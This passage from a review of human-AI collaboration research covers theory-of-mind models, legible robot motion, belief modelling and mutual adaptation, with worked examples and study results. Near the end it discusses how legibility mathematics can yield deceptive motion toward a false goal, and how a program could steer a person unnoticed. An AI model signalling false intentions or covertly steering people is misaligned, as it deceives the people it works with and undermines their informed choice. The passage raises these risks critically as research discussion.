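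People can also find an assistant more helpful without finding the work any easier. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) compared two assistants that gave alerts during a time-critical task. People rated one helpful in 92.9% of scenes and the other in 83.8%, and the gap widened as the session went on. But the two groups rated the task similarly for mental demand and frustration.

A designer therefore has to decide how much weight to give each benefit. When Zeng and colleagues removed the small deduction for long conversations, their model's scores rose in all three areas, but users had 15% to 61% more text to read.

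### Does better prediction make a better partner?

A model that predicts people more accurately might not work better with them. For example, suppose a partner is glad to be handed a plate 60% of the time and a knife 50% of the time.

| | Plate | Knife | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.60 | 0.50 | Plate |
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.20 | Plate |
| Model B | 0.54 | 0.56 | Knife |

More accurate predictions help a partner only if they improve its choice between the available actions. Model B picks the wrong object even though its predictions are much closer to the truth than those of Model A, which is badly wrong about both objects but still picks the right one.

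Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, cite a 2014 study by Travis Mandel and colleagues of an educational game. One change to a model in the study made it better at predicting how learners would respond, but the teaching policy it selected earned less reward.

It is hard to say how common this is, because researchers rarely run the tests that would reveal it. Jiang and Wang looked for experiments in which the system or the researcher chose an action, a real person responded, and the researchers scored an earlier prediction of that response. They sorted 106 works by each work's main evaluation.

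| What the main evaluation tested | Works |
|---|---|
| What another agent is thinking or feeling now | 25 |
| Whether the system achieved its objective | 40 |
| What followed an action in recorded data | 32 |
| How a person responded to an action chosen by the system or researcher | 9 |

Only two of the last nine also scored a suitable prediction. One was the educational game, and the other concerned how much people trust a robot after watching it succeed or fail. Jiang and Wang checked every experiment in 25 works on language models and found none that met all three conditions.

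Recorded data can't fully replace such a test. For example, a cook may pass a plate only when the other cook is clearly waiting for one. A model trained on recordings of this cook would learn that people are always glad to receive a plate, and a robot using it would hand out plates at bad moments. Finding out how the robot's choices affect people requires letting it make them, preferably at random between two reasonable actions.

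Each of the 2026 studies fails to meet at least one condition. Zeng and colleagues come closest, since they checked their model's predictions of how a user would reply to its drafts, but the user was simulated. The robot arm worked with real people, but the researchers scored its belief about the person's current target, not a prediction of how the person would respond to the arm's next move.

One author, who knew the expected result, reviewed all the audit's classifications. A second author checked the decisive cases without seeing the first author's results and found the same two studies. Both studies turned up only in a late, targeted search, so there may be others. The audit therefore shows that this kind of test is rare among the works it covers, not that the models predict people badly.

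Signs of theory of mind in an agent's behaviour are an even less reliable guide to teamwork. In *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* (Shaji, Hassan and colleagues, 2026), language models played a game in which partners hold different tools and must match the colours of boxes. A language-model judge searched the transcripts for signs such as taking the partner's perspective.

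MiniMax-M2 showed far fewer of these signs than the other models and often repeated work its partner had already done, but it had the second-highest success rate when playing with copies of itself. Qwen3-Coder asked the most questions and planned the most around its partner, but had the lowest success rate because it kept forgetting which tools and actions it had.

The 27 people who played with these agents mostly enjoyed it and rated the agents well. But some wanted the agents to collaborate more instead of seeming to work alone, and some found they had to give detailed instructions. The study included no significance tests, so it is more useful for suggesting what to measure than for ranking the models.

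### Help that nobody asked for

A helper can infer a goal correctly and still be a nuisance, because the person may want to do the job themselves or may be busy with something else. Horvitz therefore counted needless interruption as a harm, and recommended that systems consider what the user is attending to and delay help until it will distract them less. LookOut also made its offers easy to refuse. The user could say "go away" or close the message, and if they ignored the question, the program apologised and disappeared.

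Improving a language model's theory of mind may increase this risk. In one conversation that Gong and colleagues examined, a user says only that they took photos at an art gallery. The original model offers to answer questions, while the altered versions speculate about what the user might really want to ask. The researchers present this as more attentive listening, and it may be, but it could also irritate someone who just wanted to mention their photos.

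The soup calculation can take this into account if the loss function includes a penalty for unwanted help. Suppose the robot is sure its partner wants soup but thinks there is a 40% chance that they would prefer to make it alone. If welcome help gains 10 and unwelcome help loses 20, helping has an expected value of −2, so the robot should wait or ask. None of the kitchen models makes this calculation, because both cooks in those games always want the dish finished as soon as possible.

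Machines can also infer things that a person has chosen not to say. It is harder for a person to stop a machine from drawing conclusions from their behavior than to decline to answer a question. LookOut had to read each message that the user opened in order to guess when to help. In the robot pilot, the robot had to work out the person's picture, which the rules hid from it, but this was harmless because both players wanted the robot to succeed. Jiang and Wang use the example of an assistant that negotiates a deal and predicts how the other side will respond to each offer. The other side may have good reasons to hide how much they would accept.

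## What if the person is also guessing what the machine intends?

A person working with a machine also watches it and guesses what it will do next, so some of their actions are responses to the machine. Most of the models described so far infer the person's goal from their actions without accounting for these guesses. As a result, they can incorrectly treat an adjustment to the machine as evidence of what the person wants.

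Suppose a cook wants to chop the tomato, sees the robot heading for it, and turns to the lettuce instead. With β at 1.3, one step raises the robot's belief in "lettuce" to 0.93. The robot is right about what the cook is now doing. But if it also concludes that the cook prefers lettuce, it will take the tomato again next time, and the cook will switch to the lettuce again.

A machine can also waste effort by assuming that the person won't respond to it. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person and an AI agent who need both a hydrant and an extinguisher to put out a fire. If the agent expects the person to take the nearer hydrant whatever the agent does, it makes a long trip to the extinguisher. If it expects the person to notice where it is going, it can head for the hydrant and leave the extinguisher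 to them, which is faster for the team.

### Making a goal easy to read

The agent's plan works only if the person reads its movement correctly. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, gave the *legibility* of robot motion a mathematical definition. A motion is legible if someone watching can infer its goal quickly and confidently. It is predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. In symbols, with g* as the robot's true goal:

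legible motion maximises P(g* | path)

predictable motion maximises P(path | g*)

To plan a legible path, the robot needs a model of the observer. The usual one is inverse planning with the roles reversed, so that the robot estimates what the person would infer from its movements:

P(g | path so far) ∝ P(g) × exp(−βC(path so far, g))

C is the total cost of reaching g if the robot begins with the path so far. Planners usually sum P(g* | path so far) over the whole movement and give early moments more weight, because earlier clues are more useful.

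Suppose a robot hand is reaching for a tomato 40 cm ahead and 10 cm to the right. A plate is equally far ahead and 10 cm to the left. The hand can go straight to the tomato, or first swing out to a point 10 cm ahead and 8 cm to the right. The path so far costs the same whichever object the robot wants, so only the remaining distances matter. With β at 0.5 per centimetre and equal priors, the observer's beliefs are:

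| Path | Length | Belief in "tomato" 10 cm ahead | Belief in "tomato" 20 cm ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 41.2 cm | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Swinging right | 42.9 cm | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The detour makes the path 4% longer, but the observer can tell much sooner, and fairly clearly, what the machine intends. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that the legible path and the predictable path can differ.

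By this formula, swinging out half a metre would be even clearer, but a real observer would probably start to wonder whether the robot had a different goal. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits how far the motion can stray from what people expect. Legibility improved significantly within this limit in tests with novices, but people found motion beyond it confusing and became less confident that they knew the robot's goal.

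### Which intention to show

A person sometimes needs to know how a robot will get past them rather than where it is going. When two people meet in a corridor, each can see that the other is going to the far end, but they still have to work out who will pass on which side. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk up and down a hallway two metres wide while a robot came towards them. Each person met five versions of the robot and rated them on nine-point scales.

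| What the robot's motion signalled | Competence | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| Passing side, adapted to the person (first method) | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Passing side, adapted to the person (second method) | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Passing side, chosen at random beforehand | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| Nothing in particular | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 |

Signalling the destination kept the robot near the middle of the corridor, and participants complained that the robot ignored where they were. People changed speed less abruptly with all three robots that signalled a side. But only the two that also inferred which side the person was taking seemed more competent than the robot that signalled nothing.

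It isn't clear how much of this came from legibility. People did not rate the versions significantly differently on how quickly they could tell where the robot was going. The adaptive robots also made room for the person, which is pleasant even if no one reads it as a signal. In a second study of 45 people, legible motion helped distracted pedestrians walk smoothly, although their ratings did not consistently reflect this.

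### Showing what the machine has inferred

A machine that helps with someone else's goal needs to make clear what it thinks that goal is. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, using robots that a person steers with a game controller. The robot infers which object the person wants and adds its own movement towards it. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the person can't tell which one the robot has inferred, so they don't know whether they can stop steering.

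Their robot chooses the action a with the highest value of

λ × [log π(a | g*) − log π(a | g′)] + Q(a)

Here g* is the goal the robot has inferred, g′ is the goal most easily confused with it, and π(a | g) is the probability that a person with goal g would make that move. Q measures progress, and λ sets the weight on clarity. A move with a probability of 0.6 under g* and 0.5 under g′ scores 0.18 for clarity. A move with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 scores 1.39, so the robot may choose it even if it makes less progress.

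In a simulation with 20 people, researchers paused each trial halfway and asked the participant which of two objects the robot had inferred as their goal. This let them compare the robot's belief about the person with the person's belief about the robot, which few studies do.

| Weight on clarity | Named the inferred object correctly | Said the robot understood them | Rating of collaboration (out of 10) |
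|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 38% | 4.25 |
| Medium | 96% | 96% | 7.00 |
| High | 99% | 99% | 6.95 |

Without legible motion, people were barely better than chance at telling what the robot had inferred. The highest setting did not improve collaboration further, and some participants found it too assertive. When 15 people used a real robot arm, legible motion reduced their steering effort by 27% but lengthened the task by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds.

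Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. A clear movement towards the wrong object would reveal the mistake early. But this robot also takes more control as its confidence rises, so the person might have to fight it to correct the mistake.

### How well people read an agent's goal

All these methods depend on an accurate model of how people interpret a machine. Yu and colleagues tested such models in a series of online experiments with about 1,000 people. In one, 200 people each watched 25 routes through a small grid and said which of two goals the other agent was trying to reach. They were right 59.37% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

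The researchers predicted these guesses with two belief models that use Bayes' rule. One assumes that the agent behaves optimally, while the other takes the probability of each move from a network trained to imitate people. In a two-player version of the game, the network predicted 79% of people's moves correctly, while a model that always takes the shortest path predicted 45%.

| Predictor of people's guesses | Agreement with the guesses | Prediction loss (lower is better) |
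|---|---|---|
| Belief model assuming optimal behaviour | 49.77% | 0.928 |
| Belief model based on observed behaviour | 57.64% | 0.751 |
| The agent's true goal | 59.37% | 0.663 |

The model based on observed behaviour did better, which suggests that people don't expect others to take the best route. It is still a weak predictor. Predicting that everyone would guess the true goal would have matched people's answers slightly more often. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a model that always answered 50–50 would have a loss of 0.693, which is better than either belief model's. Both models were probably too confident about guesses that were close to random.

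A belief model, which estimates what an observer thinks an agent's goal is, can help the agent choose clear actions. Yu and colleagues trained agents with a bonus that grew as the belief model assigned a higher probability to the agent's true goal. They showed 300 people short runs by four kinds of agent: two trained this way and two ordinary ones, one of which took the shortest path. People identified the ordinary agents' goals about 55% to 60% of the time. They did significantly better with both agents trained to be clear, and best with the one whose belief model came from observed behaviour.

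### Planning around the person's beliefs

The main experiment tested whether this helps a team. A person and an agent move at the same time on a grid, where each can reach a star or a triangle. They can't talk, and they score only if both reach the same shape without colliding. The Behavior-AI agent trained with a simulated person who ignores what the agent intends, while the Belief-AI agent trained with one who infers the agent's goal and responds to it. The table shows average scores over 10,000 simulated layouts.

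| Simulated partner | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Behavior-AI | Belief-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the agent's intentions | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Infers the agent's intentions | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

With each kind of partner, the agent trained with that kind scored highest, so the simulations can't show which kind is more like a real person. But assuming too much about a partner is risky, since Belief-AI scored lower than Behavior-AI when its partner wasn't paying attention to it.

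The tests with people are more conclusive. The researchers assigned each of 400 people to one of five agents for 30 games, and the teams with Belief-AI did significantly better than all the others. The same happened with 300 people in a simpler game. In one layout, Belief-AI moved up at the start, towards its star, and 10 of 12 people also went to the star. The self-play agent moved down without making its goal clear, and only 5 of 13 people ended up at the same shape as the agent. In another layout, most of the agents waited for the person to choose, and Belief-AI had no advantage over self-play.

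People's moves also fit the idea that they were inferring what the agent intended. A model that assigned the person a random goal predicted 61% of their moves, and adding inference about the agent's goal raised this to 73%. But Yu and colleagues measured beliefs and teamwork in separate experiments, so they didn't check whether teams did better when people inferred the agent's intentions correctly. Their agents also need recordings of people, and the belief model stays fixed even if a player learns the agent's habits.

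### When both sides adapt

People differ in how willing they are to follow a machine's lead. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, built a robot that estimates this willingness. In their task, a person and the robot carry a table through a door, and the table moves only if both turn it the same way. The robot works better facing the door because its sensor has a clear view, but the person may prefer the opposite orientation.

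Each person in the model has an *adaptability*, α, the probability that they switch to the robot's plan after a disagreement. The robot considers five values from 0 to 1. If all are equally likely at first, the expected α is 0.5. One refusal to switch lowers it to 0.25 and a second lowers it to 0.17, while one switch at the start would have raised it to 0.75. The robot begins by pushing for its own plan and adopts the person's plan once it is confident that the person won't switch.

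In an online study with videos of the robot, 57% of people who began with the other plan switched to the robot's. Only 26% switched with a robot that learned people's preferences by swapping roles with them. People rated the two robots about equally on trustworthiness and teamwork.

A pilot study with 30 people produced the misreading described at the start of this section. That version of the robot assumed that people consider only the previous step. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept switching plans at the same moment. When the person returned to their original plan, which the robot had just been following, the robot inferred that the person was adapting to it. It then kept to its own plan, and some participants were very dissatisfied. Assuming a memory of three steps fixed the problem.

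People also formed beliefs about how adaptable the robot was, and the model leaves these out. In a later experiment, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had not given way over the table, 79% did not give way in the hallway either. They had seen the robot yield once and expected it to yield again. One explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground."

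When people work with language models, the person may do most of the adapting. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people who answered questions alone and then with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. People who were better at inferring what the AI knew worked better with it, but were no better at solving problems alone. Riedl and Weidmann suggest that the person adapts to the model but the model does not adapt back. This is an interpretation of a statistical pattern, since they did not measure the models' beliefs about the users. Both models are also now old.

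### From clarity to steering

A legible movement gives the person accurate information and lets them decide how to respond. The table-carrying robot also tries to change the person's choice, by sticking to its own plan until they give up theirs. This is easy to defend when the robot's plan is better for both. But the researchers prompted participants to prefer the other plan by telling them that the table was already tilted that way. People with stronger reasons for their choice might resist more, or resent the pressure.

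Dragan (2015) points out in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* that the same mathematics can also produce deception. A robot that maximises the observer's belief in the wrong goal would swing left towards the plate before taking the tomato. One test of whether a machine is informing or manipulating someone is therefore whether its signal is true. Another is whether the person would still go along with the machine if they knew what it was doing.

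The second test is harder to apply when people don't notice the influence. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) had people teach a card-sorting rule to a program that modelled what its teacher thought it knew. When the teacher seemed to overestimate its progress, the program would say, for example, that the teacher seemed to want it to learn that shape mattered, but that it had not ruled out the pattern inside the shapes. The 30 people in the analysis then chose more informative cards than they did with simpler programs. They rated this feedback more useful, but were no more confident that the program understood, and many could not tell the programs apart. The influence was truthful and served the teacher's aim, but a program with a different aim could use the same method and be just as hard to notice.

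The evidence on trust is more limited. Dragan found that predictable and legible motion improved ratings such as trust or comfort when people worked with a physical robot. In the table task, people trusted the adaptive robot more than one that never gave in, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and they were not significantly more satisfied with it. The table task was a short exercise with videos.

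Nikolaidis and colleagues also expected that people who saw the robot yield would trust it more and become more willing to follow it. In a study of 43 people, those who had refused to adapt trusted the robot more afterwards, but only 13% of them followed it in the next round. Initial trust mattered more, as people who began with more trust in the robot and less confidence in themselves were more likely to adopt its plan. This would also make them easier to lead into a bad plan.
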